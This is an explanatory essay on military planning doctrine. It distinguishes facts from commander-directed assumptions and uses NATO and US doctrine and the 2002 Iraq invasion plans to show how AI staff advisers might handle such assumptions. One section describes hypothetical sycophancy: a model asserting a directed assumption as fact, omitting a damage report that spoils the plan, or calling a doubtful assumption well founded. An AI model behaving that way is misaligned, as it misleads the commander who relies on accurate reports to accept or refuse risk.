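# Facts and Commander-Directed Planning Assumptions in the Work of AI Staff Advisers

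## Facts, assumptions and the staff adviser

Military planners distinguish facts from assumptions. A fact is a statement known to be true. A planning assumption is a supposition about the present or future that planners take as true, in the absence of facts, so that planning can continue. The planning staff makes some assumptions, and the commander or a higher headquarters directs the staff to plan on others. An AI staff adviser is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that drafts or analyses planning products for a commander and staff. The difference between facts and assumptions matters for such a system because it has to build plans on statements that nobody knows to be true, without presenting them as true.

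### The staff and its planning processes

A commander's staff consists of officers and specialists who gather information, work out options, and write plans and orders for the commander, who makes the decisions. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations), one of a staff's primary functions is to help the commander make timely and accurate decisions. The article also reports that staffs in recent exercises often failed to supply the information needed for those decisions.

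Large headquarters plan by set procedures. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)* summarizes the US Army's process of that name as an iterative method for understanding a situation and mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one possible way to accomplish the mission, which the staff can compare with others. The US joint planning process serves a similar purpose for headquarters that command several services, as does NATO operations planning for the alliance. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides the alliance's process into seven steps, from initiation to a finished operation plan.

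All three include mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what the mission requires and lists facts, assumptions, limits and risks. Hammons (2018), in *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, imagines a joint planning group that finishes its morning briefings on schedule but then stalls during mission analysis. Its members cannot agree which facts are relevant or which assumptions they need, so the group misses its scheduled meeting with the boss.

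### Facts and assumptions

Hammons takes his definition of a fact from the 2017 US joint doctrine. One of his examples is that the United States has a status of forces agreement (a treaty on the legal position of troops stationed abroad) with a certain country. Anyone with access can look that up. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011) quotes an earlier edition of the same doctrine, which gives verified locations of friendly and enemy forces as an example. A reported location that nobody has checked is therefore not yet a fact in this sense, however confident the report sounds. A fact must also be useful to the planner to be listed. Hammons points out that the sun rises in the east, which is a fact but doesn't help a planner.

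Planners rarely have enough facts. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL), states that all planning rests on imperfect knowledge and assumptions about the future. Hammons gives a typical planning assumption, that an ally will allow access to its airfields and ports at the onset of a conflict. Nobody knows whether the ally will, but a staff that assumes nothing about the ports cannot work out where the force will land, so it assumes they will be open and continues planning. Marshall gives the historical example of the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a western campaign in the First World War, which by his account rested on the assumptions that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks.

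Hammons advises planners to write facts in the present tense and assumptions in the future tense, with "will" or "shall". This is a useful habit, but tense can't reliably separate the two, because the doctrinal definition of an assumption also covers suppositions about the current situation. A statement about the present, such as that a bridge is standing this morning, is an assumption if nobody knows whether it is true.

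A directed assumption is one that the commander or a higher headquarters sets and tells the staff to plan on. A staff assumption is one that the staff proposes to fill a gap in knowledge. Suppose a theatre headquarters writes into its guidance that no other major combat operation will be under way when the plan starts (Hammons lists a sentence much like this one). For the staff one level down, that is a directed assumption. The staff may object to it, but has little means of checking it and no authority to drop it. Near the bottom of the chain, a staff might make its own assumption that the enemy's reserve will counterattack within thirty minutes of a breach, a figure from an example about an armoured battalion in Barton's *MDMP & Risk* (2025).

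Directed assumptions can look like data. US joint planners take the forces available to them from official tables, but Hammons says that in many ways the entries are themselves assumptions. When Hammons wrote, the tables came out every quarter and a detailed plan took 18 to 24 months, so the staff also had to assume which quarter's table would apply.

Marine Corps University's *Assumptions*, a course page, tells staffs to record their assumptions and update the record as planning goes on. In full form, this record is an assumption register, which lists each assumption, who set it, what depends on it and what would show it to be false. Some entries will lead to a critical information requirement, which is information the commander has named as essential to a coming decision, often because it would confirm or refute an assumption. (Marshall thinks "often" is too weak, and that the purpose of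 these requirements is to fill the gaps that assumptions cover.) Other entries will call for a branch plan, a prepared alternative for use if an assumption fails or events take another turn.

### What a directed assumption is not

*Military Joint Operational Planning Process* (2018), a planning workbook, lists the higher commander's intent, the tasks, the externally imposed limitations and the higher command's assumptions as separate items in its mission analysis step. They are easy to confuse because they all come from above, often in the same document and in the same confident prose.

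The commander's intent describes what the force must achieve and why. Barton breaks it into a broad purpose, key tasks and an end state, and advises against tying the tasks to particular routes or objectives, so that subordinates still know what to do if a bridge is gone. The assumption that the bridge stands is then false, but the intent has not changed. Intent can also rest on assumptions, however, including unstated ones. In Marshall's evacuation example, the commander intends to bring every US citizen out safely, and one of the tasks is to collect them from designated points, which works only if they can get there.

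An order tells someone to do something. Hammons gives "We will establish sea control no later than D+9" (within nine days of the start) as an example of a bad assumption, and says it is probably a task for the naval component. Writing it as an assumption takes for granted part of what the plan is meant to achieve. An instruction such as "plan on the bridge standing" is harder to classify because it is an order that contains an assumption. The staff can obey it by planning on that basis without believing anything about the bridge, and a commander cannot make them believe it by ordering them to.

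A limit restricts the commander's freedom of action. NATO counts constraints and restraints (in common staff usage, what a force must do and what it must not do) as limits, and traces them to sources such as international law, the mandate and the caveats of troop-contributing nations. "No troops may cross the border without the host government's consent" is a limit, and a staff can know for a fact that it applies. "The host government will consent" is an assumption. A staff that treats the limit as an assumption may write a branch plan for breaking it. If the staff treats the assumption as a limit, it has no reason to look for evidence that the government might refuse.

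An intelligence judgement is harder to tell apart from a directed assumption, because the two can have the same subject and nearly the same words. A judgement is a claim about the world that analysts make from evidence they have collected and processed, ideally with some indication of how sure they are. A directed assumption may have no evidence behind it. The two can disagree without anyone being at fault. For example, analysts may judge that the bridge is probably standing, while the commander directs the staff to assume it is down so that the plan survives the worse case. A reader who mistakes the directive for a judgement will wrongly believe that someone has checked the bridge.

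### Supposing, asserting and accepting a risk

A planner who writes "Assume that the river bridge will carry tanks on Tuesday" makes no claim about the bridge. The planner is supposing something for the sake of the plan, much as a mathematician supposes that a number exists in order to see what follows. Without the words "Assume that", the sentence becomes an assertion, and the planner is wrong if the bridge gives way on Tuesday, although nothing about the bridge changed when the words were removed.

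Evidence is the legitimate way to turn an assumption into a fact. Barton says staffs should try to do this with critical assumptions, through requests for information or the unit's own collection plan. An engineer's inspection on Monday could establish that the bridge can carry tanks, though the staff would still have to make the smaller assumption that it can do so on Tuesday.

Readers can also mistake an assumption for a fact when someone repeats it without its label. Hammons's advice on wording unintentionally makes this easier, because an assumption in his style is a flat "will" sentence that only the heading above it identifies as an assumption. If a planner copies just the sentence onto a logistics slide, that label is lost.

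Estimates have the same weakness. "If the bridge holds, the brigade reaches the town by noon" is a conditional estimate, which applies only if a stated assumption is true. An overall estimate also accounts for the cases in which the assumption is false, such as a detour or a halt at the river. Without its first clause, the conditional estimate reads like an overall estimate but is too optimistic.

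Accepting the risk is a third act, in which the commander decides to go ahead knowing that the assumption may be false and that the force will suffer if it is. In NATO doctrine, the commander's initial intent identifies which risks the commander accepts and which they do not. Marine Corps University has staffs send their assumptions up the chain where possible, so that the higher commander understands what risks a subordinate is accepting. It also keeps assumptions in operation plans and out of operation orders, because they "become risk during execution". A false assumption about a bridge, for example, becomes dangerous when tanks start to cross it.

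A staff adviser, human or AI, can describe that risk and argue against taking it, but only the commander can accept it, and to do so the commander has to know about it. If the label has gone missing by Tuesday, the force takes the risk without anyone having decided that it should.

### What a language model has to go on

A language model drafts a planning product from the text it has received (the directive, intelligence summaries, earlier drafts, the user's request) and from patterns in its training. The wording of that text has to show whether a statement is a fact or an assumption, for example through a heading, the phrase "assume that" or a table column. Without such wording, a directed assumption, a task and a forecast can all take the form "X will happen by Tuesday". Some systems make the distinction harder by searching a store of documents and giving the model only the passages that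 match, so a bullet point may arrive without its heading. A human officer can receive the same bullet point without its heading, but may remember the meeting at which the general said to plan on it.

Ordinary staff practice produces plenty of such text. Barton wants the staff to express much the same risks in several formats, and his sample problem statement lists the thirty-minute counterattack as a plain condition of the fight, with nothing to show whether it is a fact or an assumption. He also has the staff draw up a decision support matrix (a table of the decisions the commander may face) during wargaming, with a column linking decisions to the assumptions behind them, but he says to leave that column out of the published version. Marshall instead recommends including a column of assumption numbers in the matrix so that the staff can cross-check it against the list of assumptions. Barton's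 table is probably fine for a battalion staff that built it a few hours earlier. But if an AI adviser receives only the published matrix, Marshall's version is clearly better, since those numbers may be the only indication of which decisions rest on an assumption.

### Why planning on a directed assumption is not sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have measured it in language models. It is a natural worry here because a commander who directs an assumption has made clear what the plan should take as true, and a model that goes along can look sycophantic.

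An AI staff adviser isn't sycophantic merely because it plans on a commander's assumption. Sycophancy is defined by a sacrifice of accuracy, and the adviser sacrifices none if it labels the assumption as an assumption. "If the bridge holds, the brigade reaches the town by noon" can be accurate even if the bridge has already collapsed. Planning this way is also normal staff duty. Under the joint doctrine that Marshall quotes, subordinates treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true for planning but challenge any that look unrealistic.

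If the commander asks outright whether the bridge will hold and the model answers "yes" based only on the directive, that is sycophancy. An accurate answer would be that the last imagery is from Thursday and that the plan assumes the bridge is standing because division said to. The plan itself could be the same, word for word, in both cases. The model might also fail in less obvious ways, such as leaving a report of damage out of its summary because the report spoils the plan, or describing a doubtful assumption as well founded. The commander then gets the preferred answer about the bridge without having asked.

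## What planning doctrine asks of a subordinate given an assumption

NATO and the US armed forces have written rules, most only a sentence or two long, for a staff that receives an assumption from above. The rules broadly agree that the subordinate should plan on the assumption, but they differ on how far to test it and what to do with any doubts.

### How binding a higher assumption is in NATO

NATO issued the current edition of its planning doctrine, AJP-5, on 17 June 2026. The doctrine covers developing assumptions as part of mission analysis. At this stage, the joint operations planning group (the team that plans for an operational headquarters) finds gaps in its knowledge, such as how various actors will react to NATO's involvement, and fills them with its own assumptions. It also receives assumptions from the strategic level above it, and these "should be considered for operational-level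 planning".

That wording is weak. In the same paragraph, an assumption "has to be" logical and "must never" remove a critical problem, so the drafters could have used a stronger verb here. Taken literally, the wording lets a planning group consider a strategic assumption briefly and then drop it.

Even the stronger verbs have limited force, because NATO treats its planning policy, the MC 0133 series of Military Committee papers, as prescriptive and its doctrine as descriptive. AJP-5 is doctrine, and is mainly guidance for commanders and their staffs. A superior commander's planning directive, however, binds the subordinate because of who sent it, and in AJP-5 such directives set the boundaries of the problem that the planning group has to solve. An assumption in the directive has the same authority, regardless of the doctrine's wording on considering it.

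Much of the detailed procedure is in the Comprehensive Operations Planning Directive (COPD) of Allied Command Operations, the NATO command responsible for operations. AJP-5 provides the fundamentals for the COPD and refers to it for how the strategic commander develops military options.

The sensible reading of "should be considered" is that a planning group has to deal with each strategic assumption openly. It can plan on the assumption or go back to the strategic level and explain why it can't. It shouldn't quietly substitute its own assumption, because the two headquarters would then be planning for different problems.

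Taking an assumption back to the strategic level may be difficult. According to a footnote in AJP-5, the operational level can influence the military options by advising the strategic commander, and this is its "only opportunity to influence the planning process". That advice comes before anyone has selected an option, and operational planning starts after the selection. On a strict reading, a group that first sees an assumption in the directive is too late to influence it.

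Other passages are less strict. The operational commander's initial guidance should cover issues to raise and clarify with the superior command. The operational headquarters typically sends a liaison element to the strategic headquarters, and the planning group later drafts requests for actions that only the higher command can take. None of these passages mentions doubts about an assumption, but a planner could raise such doubts through any of these channels. The footnote is probably about choosing the option, and it would be odd to read it as a ban on asking questions later.

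### The tests of a valid assumption

Under AJP-5, a valid assumption is logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. The US joint doctrine of 2017, as Hammons quotes it, has the same list but with "essential" in place of "necessary". These criteria leave a lot to judgement. Marshall complained in 2011 that no doctrinal publication gave a method for deciding whether an assumption was valid, and proposed one himself.

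The US Army reissued its planning manual, FM 5-0, in November 2024. About a year later, Barton gave the Army's doctrinal tests for a critical assumption. Such an assumption should be likely true and necessary for continued planning, and the staff should try to turn it into a fact.

"Likely to be true" is a stricter test than "realistic", and the difference matters when a higher headquarters sets the assumption. Suppose division tells a brigade to plan for the worse case, in which a bridge is down, and analysts put the chance at 30 per cent. The assumption is realistic, and division needs it for the kind of plan it wants, but it isn't likely to be true. A brigade staff that applied the Army's test mechanically would call the assumption invalid and object to a deliberate choice by division.

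The Army's test works better for staff assumptions, where planners are usually offering their best guess. With a directed assumption, the subordinate has more reason to ask whether the higher headquarters knew how unlikely it was. One of Hammons's sample assumptions is that an adversary will use chemical or biological weapons to deny access to key airports and seaports. A planner can see why a commander would want a plan for this without thinking it more likely than not.

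Whether an assumption is necessary also depends on who is planning. A theatre headquarters may be unable to plan without assuming that the President will call up the reserves on the day deployment begins, while a signals unit in the same theatre may have the same plan whether or not that happens. Hammons wants short assumption lists that contain only what is "necessary and sufficient" for planning. Barton would also leave out any assumption that presents neither a challenge nor an opportunity. He defines an opportunity as an assumption whose failure would let the force do much more than it expected, such as pushing on after seizing ground early. This advice suits a staff shortening its own list. But if the signals unit drops a directed assumption, someone at a higher level must still keep a record of it, because other parts of the operation depend on it.

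Marine Corps University treats an assumption as invalid if the answer to any of its validity questions is "no." A staff can delete its own assumption if it fails this test, but it can't drop one the commander directed, so it can only raise the failure with the commander.

A subordinate can check whether an assumption removes a critical problem without estimating any probabilities. AJP-5 forbids such assumptions, including those that ignore what the adversary can do or credit friendly forces with unrealistic capabilities or successes. Senior US defence officials made the same point to Hammons, saying "Don't wish away the problem". The chemical weapons assumption passes this test easily because it makes the planner's job harder. An assumption that the enemy's air defences will not fire on transport aircraft looks much worse, and a planner can see that before reading any intelligence on those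 defences.

NATO makes no exception to this rule for assumptions from above. A subordinate can still misapply it, because a higher headquarters sometimes removes a problem from one unit's plan by assigning it to another. If the air component is to destroy those air defences by the second day, the transport planners may reasonably assume a clear route on the third. They should ask what happens if that takes longer and who has the task, because if nobody does, their superior has assumed the problem away.

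### The duty to challenge

US joint doctrine, as quoted by Marshall, gives the clearest rule on assumptions from higher command. Subordinate commanders base their plans on them "in the absence of proof to the contrary" and challenge any that "appear unrealistic".

A subordinate can object to an assumption that merely looks unrealistic, but needs proof to stop planning on it. In many real cases the evidence falls between these two thresholds, and the subordinate has to challenge the assumption while continuing to plan on it. Suppose a headquarters has assumed that reserves will be called up, and the President has just told reporters that a call-up would be a last resort. The remark gives a subordinate commander good grounds to challenge the assumption, but it isn't proof, so the staff continues to build its timetable around the reservists while the challenge goes up the chain of command.

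Proof is especially hard to get for assumptions about the future. A drone can photograph a collapsed bridge, but no sensor can show in March that the President will refuse a call-up in June. A subordinate will rarely have the proof to set aside such a directed assumption before the event, so challenging it is almost the only remedy.

The rule calls for a challenge when an assumption is unrealistic, but realism is only one of the three tests. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover an assumption that contradicts another in the same directive, or one that planners no longer need because someone has found out the answer. It would be strange for a subordinate to notice either problem and stay silent. Both are easier to raise than a doubt about realism, since the superior doesn't have to admit to poor judgement.

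The rule is addressed to subordinate commanders. A staff officer who doubts division's assumption would ordinarily tell the brigade commander, who decides whether to raise the doubt with division. The doubt can therefore fail to reach division because the staff officer doesn't report it or because the commander doesn't pass it on. The staff officer's share of the duty is to make sure the brigade commander knows about the problem and the evidence for it.

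This rule is old enough that its exact wording may have changed. Marshall's article appeared in the first quarter of 2011, and a new edition of the joint manual, JP 5-0, followed that August. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* replaced the August edition in 2017. According to the Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*, the manual changed again in December 2020. The definition of an assumption had barely changed by 2017. In Marshall's quotation, planners assume it to be true in the absence of facts, and in Hammons's quotation from the 2017 edition, they presume it to be true. Hammons doesn't quote the sentences about higher headquarters, so his article doesn't show whether they survived. Anyone citing the duty to challenge as current joint doctrine should check it against the edition in force.

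Some of the 2017 changes affect a subordinate who doubts an assumption. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dropped the separate terms for deliberate planning and crisis planning, reasoning that both use the same process. They added a requirement to identify operational and strategic risk for decision makers. They also linked the assessment of ongoing campaigns to the assumptions in contingency plans (plans for events that may never happen). A headquarters that works with an ally every week learns much about what the ally will permit, so its planners can base a challenge on evidence rather than intuition.

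Marine Corps University advises subordinates to send their own assumptions up the chain, where the higher headquarters may investigate them further. In Hammons's scheme, planners at a theatre headquarters also make assumptions about their superiors' decisions, including the reserve call-up and permission to fly over the adversary's territory. He says this category is often the most critical to the plan and the least complete. These assumptions help show political leaders what the plan needs them to decide.

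### The older rule that higher assumptions count as facts

An older US Army training text has a blunter rule, under which a subordinate planner treats a higher commander's assumptions "as facts bearing on the problem". The rule includes no duty to challenge them. Army lessons for different branches share much of the surrounding passage, so the wording may well come from a common staff manual.

On the first day of planning, the staff plans on the assumption under both this older rule and the joint one. The rules differ in what the staff writes down. Under the joint rule, the statement is still an assumption, which the subordinate treats as true for a limited purpose. A planner who takes the older rule literally will list it as a fact, so it will no longer be labelled as an assumption.

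The factor analysis in AJP-5 shows how such a mistake can affect later steps in planning. Planners fill in a three-column table. A factor is a significant statement "known to be true", a deduction gives its implications, and a conclusion sets out what to do about them. In NATO's example, the factor is that existing seaports can handle only limited traffic. The planners deduce that the ports are inadequate for landing large heavy forces quickly, and conclude that they must send enabling forces ahead to expand them.

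Suppose the strategic level has directed planners to assume that the host nation will double the ports' capacity by June. If someone enters this in the first column as a factor, the deduction is that the ports are adequate, and the conclusion is that no unit needs to be sent ahead. The force list then omits that unit. A reader of the list would have to trace the reasoning back through two columns to find what the omission was based on, and would find the assumption wrongly listed as a factor.

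The older rule is easier to defend in its original setting, where an assumption states a condition that must exist for a particular plan to go into effect, and planners use different assumptions to prepare alternate plans. A planner can treat the condition as a fact within one plan without making the whole operation depend on it, because the commander can turn to another plan if the condition fails. The same text also has planners consider how probable the assumptions are. When new information arrives, they change their forecasts and plans and promptly tell all staff sections.

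So "as facts" probably meant "as fixed inputs", not as things the subordinate had to believe. Used that way, the rule is reasonable if the alternate plans exist and the assumption stays inside its own plan. It becomes dangerous when the staff has had time to write only one plan, or when someone copies a line from that plan into a document with a different purpose.

### Why the Marine Corps keeps assumptions out of orders

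Under Marine Corps University's rule, assumptions belong in plans but not in orders, because an operation plan prepares a force for something it may have to do, while an operation order directs the force to do it.

A false assumption in a plan that hasn't been ordered wastes some of the staff's work and forces them to revise the plan, but once the order has gone out, it can get people killed. The commander therefore needs to settle each assumption before issuing the order. If the answer is still unknown, the commander can wait for it or accept the risk and go ahead.

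Under the less strict joint doctrine that Marshall quotes, the staff "should strive to resolve all assumptions" before issuing the order, although there may be exceptions. Marshall worries that readers will infer that work on assumptions stops once the plan is written. He is right to worry, since commanders often have to act before all the answers are in. At a minimum, he wants assumptions to inform the operational risk assessment, and the commander and staff to understand how unresolved ones could affect the operation. NATO's guidance on assumptions doesn't draw the same line as the Marine Corps'. Under AJP-5, restarting the planning process during execution is particularly relevant when planning assumptions change significantly, and a staff can notice such a change only if it has kept track of the assumptions.

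The Marine rule that assumptions should not appear in orders creates a difficulty for a subordinate who sees only the order. Suppose a brigade orders a battalion to cross a bridge at 0600 without knowing whether the bridge is still there. If the brigade staff listed this as a risk in the order, the battalion commander knows to send engineers first. If the staff simply deleted the assumptions when it converted the plan into an order, the commander has no indication that the bridge might be gone. Both orders comply with the rule, but the rule is safe only if the order states the risk in place of the assumption and the issuing headquarters keeps a record of what it assumed.

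### Directed assumptions have no formal category

"Commander-directed assumption" is a useful description, but none of these rules uses it as a formal category, so an officer who cites it as a doctrinal term will struggle to find a source. NATO refers to strategic-level assumptions and strategic planning assumptions. The joint rule Marshall quotes covers assumptions made by higher headquarters, and the older Army text covers those made by a higher commander.

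These phrases all describe an assumption that one headquarters passes down to another. They don't clearly cover a commander who tells his or her own staff what to assume. Commanders do this routinely, often without using the word "assumption". Under AJP-5, the commander's guidance for developing courses of action should specify which adversary actions and courses of action the staff is to consider. If the guidance names two enemy options, a staff that plans against only those two is assuming, at the commander's direction, that the enemy won't choose a third.

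Under the joint rule, subordinate commanders have a duty to challenge their superiors' unrealistic assumptions. A staff officer isn't a subordinate commander, so it is unclear whether such a staff shares that duty. But the reason for the duty applies at least as strongly inside a headquarters, where the person who set the assumption is nearby and can change it quickly.

### How often to challenge, and what to do when overruled

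Together, these rules require a subordinate to plan on an assumption from the level above while still treating it as an assumption. The subordinate looks for evidence about it, tells the level above if it appears unrealistic, and records the risk it creates. One way to get this evidence in NATO is to send a reconnaissance team to the theatre early. The planning group gives the team a prioritised list of things to find out, partly to confirm key assumptions.

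The subordinate also needs an alternative in case the assumption fails. AJP-5 requires branch planning if an assumption "becomes false", which may leave very little time to write the branch. Hammons has planners imagine in advance that each critical assumption has failed, and list possible branch plans from that. His method is better for any assumption whose failure would stop the operation. NATO presumably wouldn't object, since its own seaport example ends with a need for "ready alternatives".

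The rules are much less helpful on how often to challenge an assumption. The joint doctrine that Marshall quotes requires continual review of assumptions, but a staff can do a review on its own, while a challenge takes up its superior's time. People will stop listening to a staff that raises the same objection at every morning briefing, but a staff that objects once and then drops the issue may fail to pass on the evidence that would have settled it.

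The order of the planning steps suggests when a subordinate might raise a challenge again. In AJP-5, the planning group can't determine the likelihood and impact of a risk during mission analysis, because both depend on courses of action that don't exist yet. At that stage a subordinate can argue that an assumption looks unrealistic, but can't show how its failure would affect the plan. Once the courses of action exist, the staff may be able to show, for example, that two of the three would fail if the assumption is false. That new argument justifies raising the matter again, as does new evidence or an approaching order. Hammons also mentions revisiting assumptions at in-progress reviews, where planners brief senior leaders on an unfinished plan.

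When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the time available. With 72 hours to go, the first headquarters can take 24, and the next can take 16 of the remaining 48. If sending a challenge up and getting an answer takes six hours, that is more than a third of the second headquarters' time. The staff can't wait for the reply, which is a good practical reason for having subordinates plan on an assumption while they dispute it.

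The largest gap in the rules is what happens after the superior has heard the objection and kept the assumption. Under the joint rule, the subordinate must still treat the assumption as true until there is proof against it. The rules don't settle whether the subordinate should put the objection on record or tell the units below about it, or how much work to spend on a branch plan that the superior considers unnecessary.

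Under NATO's treatment of risk, an assumption can be a source of risk regardless of how the argument about it ended, so the planning group still has a reason to record it as one. Finding out whether the assumption is true may be harder, because the staff can recommend critical information requirements but only the commander can approve them. If the staff's own commander set the assumption and has just dismissed doubts about it, he or she may not want to use a reconnaissance flight to check it. The staff would then have to plan on the assumption until proof turned up, with nobody assigned to look for it.

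## The assumptions in the 2002 plans for invading Iraq

In August 2002, planners at US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, compiled briefing slides on a possible invasion of Iraq. Several of the assumptions on one slide, titled "Key Planning Assumptions", turned out to be false. The planners were all human, so the case gives a baseline for judging AI staff advisers.

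The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published the slides in *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007). Polo Step was the code name for the restricted compartment that held the plans. The planners made the slides for their commander, General Tommy Franks, who had to brief President George W. Bush, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his own subordinate commanders. The slides cover several versions of the plan. The version Rumsfeld endorsed in December 2002 had a larger invasion force than the one under discussion in August.

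### What the slides assumed

The planners assumed that the State Department "will promote creation of a broad-based, credible provisional government" before D-day, the first day of the invasion. The idea came from the Pentagon's leaders. When Rumsfeld met Franks in November 2001, his talking points recommended recognising a provisional government, according to the National Security Archive's *The Iraq War -- Part I* (2010). Another slide in the August briefing describes the planning as a "POTUS/SECDEF directed effort", meaning one directed by the president and the defense secretary. The assumption was in substance a directed one, although Central Command worded it.

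Those words were weaker than the plan needed. The assumption would have been true even if the State Department had promoted a government and failed. Battle and Blanton summarize the assumption as a government being "in place" by D-day, which is stronger than the slide's wording but closer to what the plan relied on. In *After Saddam* (2008), a study for the US Army, Nora Bensahel and colleagues at RAND report that Franks told Bush the US exit had to depend on effective Iraqi governance. Central Command also expected to help an interim government set up a security force. No such government existed on D-day. The Pentagon changed course and ruled Iraq directly, first through a reconstruction office and then through the Coalition Provisional Authority, which held power until June 2004.

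The same slide assumed that Iraqi troops would "occupy garrisons" and "not fight" US forces. The phrase "reliable partners", which often goes with this assumption, comes from Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director. It is less clear who set this assumption. RAND found substantial agreement among the planning staffs in the region that surrendering Iraqi divisions could soon help to keep order, so it was probably a staff assumption, or became one. It remained in the final version of the main war plan, OPLAN 1003V, which Central Command published in February 2003, and the plan for security after the fighting relied on those divisions. Iraqi soldiers and police largely dispersed during the fighting. The soldiers who went home did not fight US forces, but they were also unavailable to guard ministries. Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps, recalled that when his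 troops arrived in Baghdad "everybody had gone home".

A third assumption was that the "Iraqi regime has WMD capability" (weapons of mass destruction). It had support from both Rumsfeld, whose talking points of November 2001 had the heading "Focus on WMD", and the US intelligence agencies, which judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Because of this assumption, the invading troops carried protective gear, and relief planners prepared for more refugees. The assumption was false, but it was a reasonable worst case to use for protecting troops, since being wrong meant only that they carried some unnecessary equipment. Using it to justify the war required much better evidence.

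The most quoted number in the slides, 5,000 US troops left in Iraq by December 2006, comes from a chart, not from the assumptions slide. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* gives the chart's title as "Phase IV - Notional Ground Force Composition". Phase IV was the period after major combat. The chart showed the force shrinking from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, as Iraq went from "stabilisation" to "recovery" and beyond. The 5,000 is better described as an estimate of how many troops would remain if Iraq recovered on schedule, though the Archive's headline says the war plan "assumed" it. Readers can tell from "notional" that they shouldn't take the number literally, but not what it depends on.

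Central Command's planners produced the estimate, and there is no sign that any particular decision was based on the 5,000 figure. By early 2003 senior officials hoped to withdraw even faster, leaving between 30,000 and 40,000 troops by that autumn. In November 2006 there were about 144,000 US troops in Iraq, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, nearly 29 times the 5,000 the chart projected for December.

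### From the slides to the land command

Lieutenant General David McKiernan took over the land component of the invasion force in September 2002. He later complained to the journalist Thomas Ricks that commanders presented their work to Washington in PowerPoint, and that his headquarters then received slides instead of an order or a plan. "[N]obody wants to plan against PowerPoint slides", he said. He didn't claim that the slides had disguised any assumptions. The assumptions slide was clearly headed, but a bullet point leaves out most of what an assumption register would hold.

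Secrecy made it harder for a subordinate staff to fill in the rest. The August briefing describes the planning as "limited to a very small group". According to RAND, Colonel Kevin Benson was for months the only officer below brigadier general at the land command with access to the main war plan. More of his planners could read it only after its classification was lowered to Secret in October 2002.

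Even so, the assumption about Iraqi troops was still labeled as an assumption when it moved from the slides to OPLAN 1003V. The land command then wrote its own plans, including ECLIPSE II, which covered the period after the fighting. That plan listed the assumption that Iraqi civil authorities would "continue to run local and regional essential services", which was also too optimistic.

RAND notes that the land command expected to control civil order through proclamations and the existing Iraqi legal system, although its planners did not list this as a planning assumption. They also took an effective local police force for granted when they calculated how many brigades they would need to keep Iraq secure. Other US planners had treated the police as an open question. The website for War and Decision (2008), a memoir by the Pentagon's policy chief, Douglas Feith, has a prewar plan for public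 order. The plan's "Red-letter" issues, which needed further evaluation, include whether the US could use the Iraqi police to maintain order. It is unclear whether the planners who calculated the number of brigades knew about this doubt.

The divisions at the end of this chain received even less detail. Major General David Petraeus, who commanded the 101st Airborne Division, recalls in *On Point II*, a US Army history, that the land command's postwar plan was "relatively general". He says its themes seemed sound, but their practical meaning was not very evident. A division staff can do little to test an assumption stated so generally.

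### The 1999 exercise

Central Command had examined the same questions in June 1999, when it held a seminar under the Marine general Anthony Zinni on how to manage change in Iraq after Saddam Hussein. The seminar was called Desert Crossing. According to the Hoover Institution, more than 70 people took part, including officials from the State and Defense departments, the National Security Council and the CIA. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006) describes the exercise as a feasibility study for part of the war plan of the time. The exercise tested a "worst case" and a "most likely" case.

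The participants in 1999 warned that rival forces would compete for power and that Iraqi society could fragment along religious or ethnic lines. If the United States set up a transitional government, some expected a period of widespread bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. The participants also worried that secure borders and restored order would not stabilise Iraq if the new government looked weak or subservient to outsiders. A lack of credibility was therefore one of the main risks to the new government. The 2002 planners wrote "credible" into their assumption about that government, which comes close to assuming away a critical problem, which NATO's doctrine forbids.

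Zinni's plan had called for 400,000 troops, which he said was 240,000 more than Rumsfeld approved. Blanton told CBS News that the exercise suggests the US would have ended up with a failed state even with the larger force. A seminar can't establish that, because its results are the participants' judgements, but a rough calculation makes their pessimism easier to understand. RAND's guide for keeping order after a war, based on experience in Bosnia and Kosovo, is 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. By that guide, a country of 25 million would have needed 500,000 soldiers, so 400,000 (16 per 1,000) would still have been too few. RAND counts about 15,000 soldiers available for security in Baghdad at the start of the occupation, when the city had 6.2 million people, or 2.4 soldiers per 1,000.

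Before the invasion, Zinni, who had retired, called Central Command and told the staff to revisit Desert Crossing. By his account, they answered, "What's that? Never heard of it." One phone call doesn't prove that everyone there had forgotten the exercise. But nothing on the 2002 slide, as Battle and Blanton quote it, would have pointed readers to the exercise that had cast doubt on the assumption about a credible government.

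### Mistaken for facts, or never tested?

Two different failures could explain what happened. Planners can stop labeling an assumption as an assumption, or they can keep the label but neither test the assumption nor prepare for it to be wrong. In the second case, the plan still depends completely on something everyone can see is an assumption.

The usual reading is closer to the first. Blanton called the assumptions "delusions", a word that implies belief and that several news organisations repeated. Some officials did talk as if the matter were settled. According to the National Security Archive (2013), Vice President Dick Cheney told a veterans' organisation without qualification that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. He said this on 26 August 2002, eleven days after the date of the assumptions slide. The first public portions of the October intelligence estimate also lacked caveats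 and dissents that were in the classified text. An intelligence judgement had therefore lost its label, but this happened in public argument about the war, outside the war plan.

RAND's history supports the second reading. It calls the prevailing assumptions "not unreasonable", or at least no less reasonable than gloomier ones, which is generous given what Central Command's own exercise had found in 1999. It says the problem was that nobody seriously challenged the assumptions. It suggests that once Bush had decided on war, officials may have taken doubts about the aftermath for bureaucratic obstruction. The Army sponsored the study and might have preferred to see civilians take the blame, but the history also criticises the generals for treating the aftermath as someone else's job.

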